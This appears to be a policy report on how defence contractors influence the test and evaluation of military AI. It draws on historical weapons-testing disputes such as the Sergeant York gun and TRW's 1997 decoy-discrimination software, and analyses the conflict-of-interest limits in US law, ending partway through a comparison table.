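# Defence contractors and the standards used to evaluate military AI

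## What does it mean to evaluate military AI, and who takes part?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in drone footage, help aim weapons, predict when an engine will need repair and draft paperwork. The US Department of Defense (or Department of War, as the administration has called it since late 2025) reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Each use requires test and evaluation, the military's term for measuring how well a system performs and judging whether that is good enough for its military purpose.

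An evaluation norm is any accepted rule for judging a system. Such rules cover what testers measure, what data they use, who does the testing and what score is good enough. Government offices issue the official rules, but firms that sell AI, simulators and training to armed forces help write some of the rules that apply to their own products. The firms often know the technology better than the buyer does, which is a good reason to involve them. But a seller that helps write the rules may make them favour its own product, on purpose or without noticing.

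### Kinds of testing, and the documents around them

Developmental testing happens during design to find faults and check the system against its specification, and the maker usually takes part. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary military users try the system in the field under realistic combat conditions. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and the government both carry out developmental tests, while the government carries out operational tests before full-rate production or deployment.

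US testing law is strictest for a class of large purchases called "major defense acquisition programs" (major programmes). The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve every operational test plan for these programmes. The Pentagon also has faster purchasing routes, such as middle-tier acquisition, the software pathway and "other transaction" agreements, each with its own rules.

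Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project since 2017, shows why trials with real users matter. Its early software impressed an audience that included the deputy defence secretary, but the Pentagon learned little from that demonstration about how useful the software would be in the field. By the end of 2017, the team had algorithms working on drone footage in Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, as Lawfare recounts from Katrina Manson's book on the project. A contractor later helped make the software useful to the same operators, who found that its models could sometimes detect people and vehicles.

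A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems cheaply and repeatedly. Doctrine is the official written guidance on how a force fights and uses its equipment. A trust framework is a document or toolkit listing the properties a system must show before people should rely on it. The Pentagon calls its own framework Responsible AI. It is based on five principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable), and one of its stated aims is to speed up adoption by giving users grounds for confidence.

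### Four decisions behind a verdict

Evaluating a military AI system requires deciding how the military will use it, what to measure, which data to test on and what score counts as a pass. A defence contractor can take part in any of these decisions.

Doctrine defines how a military intends to use AI, and what the Pentagon calls a concept of employment defines the intended use of a single system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) urges testers to get involved while developers are still working out that concept, because AI development and the plan for using the system affect each other.

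The choice of measure matters because technical measures of performance may not track operational performance, as CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns. Two common measures are recall, the share of real targets that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that raises an alarm at everything has perfect recall but is useless.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, sets unusually exact rules on data and distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on a training set and tune it on a validation set. Developers and testers share a test set, so that both score the model in the same way. Testers also keep an independent test set, known as held-out test data, which overlaps with none of the others, includes unfamiliar conditions and never goes to the developer. Without it, a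 high score may mean only that the developer has prepared the model for that particular test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards agency, has taken a similar approach. Its evaluation platform, unveiled in July 2026, grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

There is less agreement on how much evidence is enough. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, examines the "assurance case", a structured argument from test evidence that a system is trustworthy enough to field in particular conditions. Each armed service sets its own threshold for that evidence, including the sample sizes and statistical methods it accepts. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy is not required to review the Air Force's file before starting its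 own evaluation of the same model for ship turbines.

An invented example shows how much can hang on the data alone. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets in clear weather and 60% in fog, and the pass mark is 85%. In a test where 90% of the targets appear in clear weather, the score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%,

and the detector passes. In a test where 40% of the targets appear in clear weather, the score is

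0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%,

and it fails. The product is the same in both tests, so whoever chooses the mix decides the verdict. The tipping point comes when about 71% of the targets appear in clear weather.

The other decisions can change the result just as much. If doctrine limits the detector to clear days, the test leaves out fog and the score is 95%. The detector passes on either mix if the pass mark is 70%, but fails on both if it must score 85% in each kind of weather. None of these choices is dishonest in itself. An army that expects to fight in a desert has good reason to test mostly under clear skies. An honest mix matches where the force will use the system, but choosing it requires a forecast about future wars, and reasonable people will disagree about that forecast.

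Real systems have shown larger gaps than the invented one. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions but badly after a subtle change, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Military Times later put the program's accuracy in real conditions at roughly 25%, although it had reported 90% confidence in its answers. Second-hand figures in *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, show a similar drop for Maven. Its models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground.

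### Why AI leaves more room than a gun

A firm could also test a gun only on dry days, but an experienced officer would know what was missing. For an artillery piece, a few numbers describe the limits of good performance: minimum and maximum range, precision and rate of fire. Within those limits, behaviour changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict most of the exceptions, such as the sudden changes that aircraft and shells undergo near the speed of sound. They can therefore measure performance at a handful of points and estimate performance between them.

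That method does not work for machine learning. A model derives its logic from patterns in training data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns that failures may be scattered among ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. No theory predicts where they will occur. Standard statistical test designs assume smooth behaviour between the tested points, so they tend to overstate how predictable such a system is. Averages mislead for the same reason. The guidebook recommends studying average and worst-case performance separately and having testers search for inputs that make the model fail. Testers cannot try every input, and their choice of cases matters much more than it does for artillery.

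Test results can also go out of date. Developers retrain models, and even an unchanged model can perform worse as real-world conditions drift away from its training data. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to support re-evaluation after updates or drift, but the deployment timetable makes this harder. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered that the Pentagon be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing vendors. Courtney points out that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer.

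Specifications for military AI are often loose. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capability as fast as possible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, this left them unable to hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and that they were adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. The report also found vendors offering federal agencies AI features that nobody had specified. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. When a buyer has not written down what counts as success, the seller's definition is the most likely to be used.

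The widest gap in the evaluation standards is for generative AI, which produces text and images. The 2024 manual explicitly excludes it until there are better procedures, and the 2025 guidebook describes testing it as a discipline "still in its infancy". In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies to speed its adoption of advanced AI.

### The participants and their interests

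AI vendors have the most obvious stake in evaluations. Palantir is the main industry partner on Maven, and the ceiling on its contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, so Palantir's actual income could be lower. For the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, proposals for targeting software included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army rejected those fees, but they give an idea of how much a favourable evaluation can be worth to a vendor.

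Simulation and training firms sell virtual test ranges, synthetic data, exercises and courses. They benefit more from evaluators accepting simulated evidence than from any one system passing, because every later test then needs a simulator. They also have good reasons to promote simulation, since live trials cannot safely reproduce every rare or dangerous situation, and the automated tools that search for a model's weak spots need an accredited simulation to already exist. The agenda for ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a meeting of the testing profession, includes an industry panel, moderated by a technologist from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, on how a "Digital Proving Ground" overcomes the limits of physical testing.

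Evaluation firms sell testing services. The same agenda lists a manager of a DOT&E contract held by the engineering company KBR. The Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, also has a contract for test and evaluation services. Such a firm earns its fee whether the system passes or fails, but it may want repeat business from a client who prefers favourable results. It also gains whenever a norm calls for the kind of test it sells. One company can belong to several of these groups.

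Non-profit research centres have no product to sell. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs a federally funded centre, supplies DOT&E with analysis and keeps a repository of its test data, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes. But the institute depends on government sponsors for its income, and they too can want a particular answer.

Programme offices, the military teams that manage a purchase, also have a stake in the test results, even though they work for the buyer. GAO has found that weapons programmes regularly start from unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in testing. When tests expose faults, costs rise and schedules slip, so a programme manager whose career depends on delivery may want the system to pass nearly as much as the vendor does.

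Independent testers, such as DOT&E and the operational test agencies of the Army, Navy and Air Force, gain least from a favourable result. Any bias they have probably runs towards more testing. But their separation from the developer makes testing harder. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many research methods for testing AI do not suit Pentagon purchases, because one organisation develops the system and another has to test it. Outside testers need access to the model and its training data, and the programme office has to secure that access from the developer.

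DOT&E is also short of staff. A reorganisation that began in May 2025 cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of that drop had routine causes, such as completed tests and cancelled programmes, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could use middle-tier acquisition to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. In August 2026 two members of Congress protested after the office removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

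The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys AI and issues guidance on testing it, has a similar problem. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the CDAO's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. This leaves fewer people in government with the time and knowledge to check what firms propose, though none of it proves that firms gained influence over the norms.

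### Conflict of interest and misconduct

A person or firm can have a conflict of interest because of their position, without having committed any misconduct. US procurement rules use the term organisational conflict of interest for a situation in which a firm's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. The conflict exists even if the firm's advice is excellent.

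Suppose the maker of the detector that performs poorly in fog advises the army to test it with 90% of targets in clear weather, because its engineers collected their images over one dry summer and think them typical. The firm has a conflict of interest but has done nothing wrong, though the army may still buy a detector that fails in fog. If the engineers knew the army was going somewhere foggy and hid the 60% figure, that would be misconduct. The law restricts some conflicts of interest in advance, without requiring proof of bad faith, and research on drug trials suggests that a sponsor's interest can influence results without any fraud.

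A vendor's seat on a drafting committee shows that it has a conflict of interest and an opportunity to influence the norms. Showing influence requires evidence that a norm came out differently because the vendor was there. Harm is even harder to show, because it also requires evidence that the changed norm let through a system that did worse in service than its score had indicated, or kept out a better one.

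## What has happened when sellers supplied the evidence for weapons?

The public record on four American weapons of the 1980s and 1990s shows who set the test, who chose the data and who checked the result. The weapons are an anti-aircraft gun, an armoured troop carrier, a missile for shooting down other missiles, and software for telling nuclear warheads from decoys. The software most resembles today's military AI, because the dispute was over a classification algorithm and the data its maker used to score it.

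### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York, also known as DIVAD, was a radar-directed gun with twin 40 mm barrels, meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army, which wanted it quickly, had two firms develop rival designs in parallel, let each give up some requirements to save money, and combined developmental and operational testing in one short trial. Ford Aerospace won the contract.

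The rival prototypes had shown faults during the competition, and the winner was supposed to fix them. GAO told Congress in 1984 that a check test begun in November 1981 indicated Ford had not fixed them. The Army had planned a seven-month reliability trial by its own testers, but abandoned it when the prototype Ford delivered proved unfit to test. Some reliability tests went ahead under the joint direction of Ford and the Army's project manager, a departure from normal procedure according to GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983).

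The best-known charge against the programme is that it staged tests. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser* reports an allegation by congressional investigators that, for one test, the sensors that aimed the guns had been programmed to zero in on a spinning object. If so, the testers gave the gun a cue for finding its target. This is a second-hand account of an allegation, and much weaker evidence than GAO's record of failed and cancelled tests.

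Congress eventually agreed to more money only if the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, certified that the gun met its contract specifications. The Pentagon's new operational test office monitored the trials that followed. Its director, Jack Krings, looked beyond the specifications and told Time that in simulated combat the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion. He said it offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). Ford did not suffer much from the cancellation. When the government settled with the company, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) concluded that Weinberger had apparently done Ford a favour.

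### Why Congress created the operational test office

Congress created Krings's office in 1983, when the gun was already in trouble but still two years from cancellation. Reformers in both parties complained that the armed services were testing weapons they had already decided they wanted, and that the results reached Congress through officials responsible for developing those weapons. The new law set up a director outside the services who would report to both the defence secretary and Congress.

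The Sergeant York was a prominent example in that argument and then became an early test of the office's authority. The scandals described below came after the law, so they cannot have prompted it. They show that the problem continued despite an independent office, even before the 2025 reorganisation cut most of the office's civilian posts.

### The Bradley and the army's own test conditions

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. Critics thought that a hit would set it on fire or detonate the ammunition inside. Testers can check this by shooting real munitions at a real vehicle, which is called live-fire testing. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the defence secretary's office, pressed for live-fire tests that reflected combat. The Army designed and ran the tests itself rather than leaving them to the manufacturer, FMC.

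According to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), the first phase of testing did not give a realistic picture of how vulnerable the vehicle was or how many casualties to expect. The Army had gathered too little information, set test conditions that influenced the outcome, and left expected casualties and "catastrophic kills" (hits that destroy a vehicle outright) out of its report. GAO recommended that the second-phase report use both live-fire results and the Army's vulnerability models, and that testers use more up-to-date stand-ins for enemy weapons.

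A second phase began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it during a disagreement with the Department of Defense, according to another GAO report from that November, also titled *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). The next plan had gaps too. It provided too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to support statistical conclusions, and the Army intended to use computer models to analyse the results, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987).

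Even so, live-fire test results had led the Army to decide by December 1987 to move the Bradley's ammunition, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), from the Project On Government Oversight, a group that campaigns for tougher testing, credits Burton's tests with forcing the Army to rework the armour and fire protection, and so with saving American lives. Nobody can count those lives, but the redesign is documented. Congress later made live-fire testing a legal requirement.

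### Patriot in the Gulf War

In early 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to stop them with Patriot missiles made by Raytheon. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon plant that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged.

Nobody had designed a test, so the evidence consisted of wartime crew reports, patchy radar records and damage on the ground. The Army's own Patriot project manager led the scoring. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky. The Army claimed lower rates of actual success and kept reducing them, first to about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then in April 1992 to just over 70% and 40%.

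GAO reviewed the Army's files that year and found the strongest kind of evidence that a Scud's warhead was destroyed, such as Patriot fragments in the wreckage, for only about 9% of engagements. That figure is often misquoted as Patriot's success rate. The true rate could have been higher, and GAO concluded that the data to establish it did not exist.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that the true rate was lower still. He and his colleague George Lewis reviewed television footage of the engagements and concluded that Patriot had destroyed very few warheads, perhaps none. The missile's defenders replied that slow, uncalibrated press video could not support such a finding, though a panel of physicists judged the method more favourably. The rate also depended heavily on what counted as a success, because a Patriot could break up a Scud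 or knock it off course without stopping the warhead from exploding on a city.

### TRW and the 1997 flight test

In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing an interceptor that would destroy a nuclear warhead in space by ramming it. An attacker can release balloons and other decoys alongside the warhead, so the part that rams it, the "kill vehicle", has to pick out the right object. Boeing and Raytheon competed to build the kill vehicle, and Boeing's subcontractor TRW wrote software to distinguish the warhead from the decoys.

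At long range, the kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects each object only as a point of light whose brightness changes as the object turns. TRW's software extracted measurable characteristics, called "features", from each signal and compared them with "reference data", predictions of the features each type of object would display. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. Its accuracy therefore depended on the quality of the predictions about the enemy's warhead and decoys, much as a modern classifier's accuracy depends on its training data.

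Nira Schwartz joined TRW as a senior engineer in September 1995 and evaluated a planned add-on, a filter to extract more features from the signals. In February 1996 she told the company that the filter could not do this for various objects an enemy might release, and demanded that TRW inform its customers. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. TRW dropped the filter that October, saying the filter needed more computing power than the kill vehicle had. Schwartz later extended her suit to the main software and to TRW's reports on its first flight test. TRW denied improperly manipulating the data.

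#### What the firms reported, and on which data

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), written for Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman, gives the fullest account of that test. In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's sensor past a mock warhead and a group of decoys without trying to hit them, and TRW ran its software on the recordings afterwards. Programme officials regarded the flight as an experiment and added scoring the software to its objectives just before launch.

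Boeing set numerical requirements for its sensor, then waived most of them before the flight because it already knew of several faults. The sensor ran warmer than intended, a noisy power supply created false targets, and the false-alarm rate was more than 200 times what Boeing's requirement allowed. In August 1997 the two firms still reported a "success" and "excellent" sensor performance, and said that the software had picked out the mock warhead.

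The software's tracking function was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand and passed the signals to TRW. TRW then scored the software on only about a third of those signals, and the firms first put this in writing in April 1998. The Pentagon later commissioned an inquiry by Brendan Godfrey, the head of the Air Force's basic research office. Godfrey (2007) reported in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* that the analysed stretch lasted 17 seconds. Boeing had reported about 54 seconds of target signals in all.

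The firms had reasons for leaving out the rest of the data. Early in the flight the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and it kept losing the objects. In the last seconds the images blurred as the sensor flew past the objects. Boeing said this would not happen in a real interception, where the kill vehicle keeps closing on its target. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used every second of unblurred data. When TRW added several more seconds in 1998, the software began to raise the rank of one decoy, though it still ranked the warhead first. An analysis for Godfrey found about 7 additional usable seconds, which showed the same pattern. Some critics counted 11 and believed the software would have chosen the decoy in the end.

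TRW also revised its predictions. By December 1997 it had seen the decoy's rank climb and changed the model that generated the reference data. With the new reference data, the software gave the warhead more weight and selected it. Engineers routinely fix models after a trial, and the firms disclosed this change in a briefing. But once a developer has adjusted the expected answers to fit a recording, that recording is no longer evidence that the software works. Only a new flight could have supplied that evidence. For the same reason, the Pentagon's 2024 manual requires held-out test data for AI.

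#### Postol's objection

Postol took up the case in a letter to the White House in May 2000. In *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, he argued that the flight data contained nothing that could reliably identify a warhead. The method depended on detecting a regular oscillation in the signal, caused by the warhead's wobble, but his frequency analysis showed no dominant oscillation for any of nine objects. The warhead stood out only by its brightness and the ratio of its brightness in two infrared bands. Both changed as it turned, and an enemy could alter them with a different surface coating.

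He said the analysts had picked the moments when the warhead happened to be brightest and then changed the expected values to match. He compared this to rolling a pair of dice, discarding every result except double ones, and claiming to be able to predict double ones.

The arithmetic shows how much such selection could matter. A program that guessed blindly among nine objects would be right one time in nine, or 11%. If an analyst could try it on three unrelated stretches of data and report the best result, the chance of at least one correct guess would be

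1 − (8/9)³ ≈ 30%.

Even an honest success on one warhead in one flight is weak evidence, and it is weaker if the analyst chooses which stretch of the flight to use after seeing the data. Nobody has shown that TRW tried several stretches and kept the best, and stretches of a single flight are not independent tests.

#### Reviews that started from the sellers' data

Two groups checked TRW's software while the Justice Department was deciding whether to join Schwartz's suit. The first, Nichols Research Corporation, was a support contractor to the project office. Its engineers read the code line by line and tested it in 48 simulated attacks. The software met Boeing's requirements in 45 of them, but the attacks were simple, and Nichols gave the software exact data in advance on how the warhead and decoys would look. The decoys in the flight test were more complex than those in any of the simulations.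 Nichols never ran the software on the flight data, citing limited resources, although its engineers told GAO that this would take two weeks once they had all the information they needed.

An investigator on the case doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office turned to a standing advisory group, the Phase One Engineering Team. Five scientists from three federally funded research centres, including two scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, did the review. They wrote their own versions of the software's critical functions and got essentially the same results as TRW. They judged the software well designed but fragile, because it was unlikely to work if the objects did not look as predicted.

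However, the team worked from signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, the same third of the total, rather than from the sensor's raw data. It built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. A team member defended this by pointing out that Schwartz had not accused the firms of tampering with the raw data. A reviewer who works this way can catch errors in the seller's calculations but is unlikely to catch errors in the seller's choice of data.

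GAO concluded that neither review had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim. It did not rerun the software either, because it lacked the engineers and computers. It found that the firms had disclosed the test's key results and limitations to the project office by April 1998, but it criticised undefined words such as "excellent". A companion GAO report for Representative Edward Markey, also titled *Missile Defense* (2002), said that the project office relied on Boeing to oversee TRW. Boeing said its duty was only to check that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable.

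Scientists also disagreed about who should have done the second review. Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the five reviewers were "insiders", unlikely to be very critical of missile defence, and that a fair panel would have included known critics. The official who commissioned the review said he had wanted people who already understood the subject and could finish in a month or two, although they took about eight months.

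#### How the dispute ended

The Justice Department declined to join the suit in March 1999, relying mainly on the two reviews. A court later dismissed it, partly because the Pentagon withheld classified documents as state secrets. Berman and Grassley had objected to that tactic, arguing that the court could hear at least some of the allegations without secret material (Howard Berman's office, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003). The case was dismissed, so no court decided whether TRW's claims were false.

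GAO did not determine whether there was fraud either, although the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that it had "found no fraud". Subrata Ghoshroy, GAO's lead technical analyst on the case, later accused it of avoiding the question. Ghoshroy (2005) wrote to Berman that Congress had asked whether TRW had falsified or covered up data, but GAO's lawyers had changed the question to whether the contractors had disclosed the key results. He thought the published report wrongly cleared both firms. GAO (2006) stood by its work. It said it had changed the question to stay out of an ongoing lawsuit, three internal reviews had not substantiated his charges, and it had seen no concrete evidence of false claims. It conceded that it had explained the change badly to Congress.

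Godfrey's inquiry concerned the two Lincoln Laboratory scientists on the review team, not TRW. He found no research misconduct in their use of the 17-second window, which he considered partly a matter of professional judgement. He also found no misconduct in their silence about the sensor's faults, though he thought they should have discussed them. Postol was not persuaded, and maintained in The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, that an earlier MIT inquiry had found that the claims of success could not be true. Godfrey said the same inquiry had raised six questions that needed investigation.

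The evidence does not support Postol's charge of an orchestrated hoax, since the firms did disclose the weaknesses, though slowly and under flattering headlines. It also falls well short of showing that the software worked. TRW's software was never used against a real warhead, because the Pentagon chose Raytheon's kill vehicle and stopped funding Boeing's in 2000. That choice was not based purely on merit. A Boeing team had misused internal Raytheon documents, and Howard Berman's office said the competition collapsed as a result.

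### The buyer also wanted a pass

Later flight tests in the same programme were easier. The Pentagon had planned to use nine objects in the first two attempts to hit a warhead, but it used two, a mock warhead and one large balloon. Postol suspected that officials were hiding the 1997 failure. The officials told GAO that they were following an expert panel's advice to prove they could hit a simple target before adding decoys.

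The contractors disagreed about how hard the test should be. Boeing and TRW recommended cutting the number of objects from nine to four. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle flew in both tests, wanted to keep all nine because it was confident of finding the warhead and would have to change its software for a smaller set. One senior official also objected to the cut, but the government's programme manager chose two objects. A simple first trial is sensible engineering, but continuing to use easy targets was a problem. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the programme, later intercept tests used decoys that did not look like the warhead and were easy to tell apart from it.

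The military's own interest is just as visible in the older cases, and excluding the contractors would not have removed it. Ford and the Army's project manager jointly directed the Sergeant York's reliability tests. The Army, not FMC, set the test conditions that influenced the Bradley's results, and the Army's project manager for Patriot scored that system's performance.

It would also have removed people whom the evaluators needed. TRW's engineers understood the software best, and GAO could not assess the sensor properly until it hired outside specialists. The contractors added to the problem in 1997 by controlling the material. Boeing and TRW processed the signals, generated the reference data and chose which seconds to analyse, and the government's reviewers accepted all three as their starting point.

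### Scandals are a skewed sample

These cases are well known because something went wrong and somebody fought about it in public. They cannot show how often sellers or programme offices distort results, because four bad tests would leave the same record whether there were ten programmes or a thousand. They could overstate the problem, since hundreds of routine, honest tests never led to a congressional hearing, or understate it, since distorted tests that nobody challenged did not lead to one either. Schwartz lost her job and Burton had to fight the Army, and others in their position may have kept quiet.

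The four cases also lack a comparison group. Measuring how much the seller's involvement changed the results would require similar weapons whose makers played no part in producing the evidence. In these cases, the maker's role ranged from slight in the Bradley's tests to dominant in TRW's. Only TRW's product was a classifier, and a single flight past nine objects in 1997 is weak evidence of how a vendor will score a neural network today.

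## What stops a seller from judging its own product, and does it reach AI?

Section 4171 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, keeps the maker of a large weapon out of the operational test that comes before full production. Congress enacted it in 1989. It did not stop TRW from scoring its own warhead-finding software in 1997, because that year's flight was an experiment during development, not an operational test. The restriction to operational tests matters more for AI, because much of the judging happens on benchmarks and in developmental testing. The Pentagon also buys AI by several routes that avoid the "major programme" label, on which most of the section depends.

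### What section 4171 forbids

Under clause (a), a major programme that buys a major weapon system may not go beyond "low-rate initial production", the small first batch, until its operational testing is complete. Congress extended this rule to parts of the missile defence system in 2017.

Under clause (b), the Director of DOT&E must approve the test plan, including its projected funding, in writing before testing starts. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same report as the defence secretary, who may attach comments but may not edit it. The Pentagon can still send a weapon into use before the Director has reported on it, in which case the report must follow "as soon as practicable".

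The gate suits products made in a factory, but a vendor can copy a finished AI model to every unit in the force in one afternoon and may have a new version a month later. The Pentagon could treat a model's first wide release as the equivalent of full production, but the clause doesn't require it to.

Clause (d) bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of a major programme, unless the Pentagon plans for them to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat. For a tank, that might let in a few mechanics. An AI vendor whose engineers will retrain and adjust the model throughout a deployment has a much stronger claim to the exception, and those engineers are the people best placed to get a good score out of the model. But excluding them would make the test less realistic if the force will depend on them in war.

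Clause (e) covers advice and criteria. Under (e)(1), the Director may not hire anyone to advise on testing a system if they have helped develop, produce or test it for the military or for another contractor. Under (e)(2), the Director can waive this rule by finding in writing that enough safeguards ensure the adviser's impartiality. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver, and the Director must describe each one in the office's annual report. A waiver makes sense in a narrow field, where the few people who understand a system may all have worked on it.

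The most important rule for evaluation norms is (e)(3), which bars a contractor that has helped develop, produce or test a system from being involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation in the operational test. The waiver in (e)(2) does not apply to this ban. The only exemption is for firms that did nothing but test the system for the government, which leaves room for specialist evaluation companies.

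Under (e)(3), the maker of the hypothetical detector that finds 95% of targets in clear weather and 60% in fog could not choose the mix of weather, the measure or the pass mark for its operational test. The maker could still help write the doctrine that limits the detector's use to clear days, propose the performance requirement years earlier, or design the benchmark that persuades the army to consider the product. The ban covers only the criteria for one kind of test of one system, so it does not apply to general guidance on testing military AI, even when vendors help draft that guidance.

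Under clause (h), an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or a review of design documents does not count as the operational test that clause (a) requires. Because of the word "exclusively", a programme with two days in the field and ten thousand simulated runs would satisfy clause (h). The Director would then judge under clause (b) whether that was enough, so the protection would depend on a DOT&E official knowing enough about the simulator to object.

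Under clause (f), the budget of the system under test pays for the test, so a programme manager who agrees to more testing has less to spend on everything else. The Director's power to approve the funding partly offsets this.

### Which systems the section covers

The clauses differ in scope. Clause (b) takes its definition of a major programme from a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code. That definition covers programmes that meet the general legal definition and any others that the Director designates. The Director could therefore designate an AI system bought through a rapid pathway and gain the right to approve its test plan.

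Designation probably would not trigger the ban on the maker's staff. Clause (d) refers back to the definition in clause (a), which covers only programmes buying major weapon systems and does not mention the Director's power to designate. On a plain reading, the maker's employees could therefore legally help to run the test of a designated AI system under a plan the Director had approved. The Director could refuse to approve such a plan but would not be legally required to.

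It is less clear whether clause (e)(3), the ban on setting criteria, applies only to major programmes, and the answer matters a great deal for AI. The clause refers to "a system" without mentioning major programmes, whereas Congress expressly limited clause (d) to them. This difference suggests that Congress meant the ban to be wider. Clause (c), on how many test articles to buy, also has a rule for systems outside the major class, so the section as a whole is not confined to that class. However, (e)(3) refers to "the" operational test and evaluation, which could mean only the test that the earlier clauses require. The wider reading seems better, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.

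Even on the wider reading, (e)(3) has no operational criteria to protect unless someone holds an operational test. The legal definition of operational testing covers only weapons, equipment and munitions for use in combat, which includes targeting software but not a chatbot that drafts personnel reports. Section 4171 also does not require an operational test for systems outside the major class.

### The rapid pathways

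Middle-tier acquisition is for systems that the Pentagon expects to prototype or field within about five years. Congress excluded these efforts from the general definition of a major programme, so clauses (a) and (d) do not apply to them, and clause (b) applies only if the Director designates one. As of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, or about 14%, according to Military Times' report on GAO's June 2026 review. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand this oversight. Most middle-tier efforts therefore escape independent review, but the 110 cover every kind of military equipment, so the share of middle-tier AI that escapes review cannot be inferred from this figure.

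The software pathway is for software that developers update continually. The 2019 law that created it bars the Pentagon from treating software bought this way as a major programme unless a senior acquisition official directs otherwise. Much as with the middle tier, a large AI system can stay outside the strictest testing rules whatever it costs, because the pathway determines its legal class.

An other transaction agreement is a type of contract that lets the Pentagon deal with a company outside most federal procurement rules, which attracts commercial firms that would otherwise stay away. Section 4171 still applies if the agreement pays for part of a major programme, but it mostly does not if the agreement stands alone, as OpenAI's 2025 agreement for prototypes did.

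| Route | DOT&E must approve the operational test plan | Maker's staff may not help run the test | Maker may not set operational test criteria | Procurement conflict-of-interest rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major programme | Yes | Yes, for major weapon systems, with the combat-support exception | Yes | Yes, on ordinary contracts |
| Middle tier | Only if the Director designates it | Probably not | Probably, if there is an operational test | Yes, on ordinary contracts |
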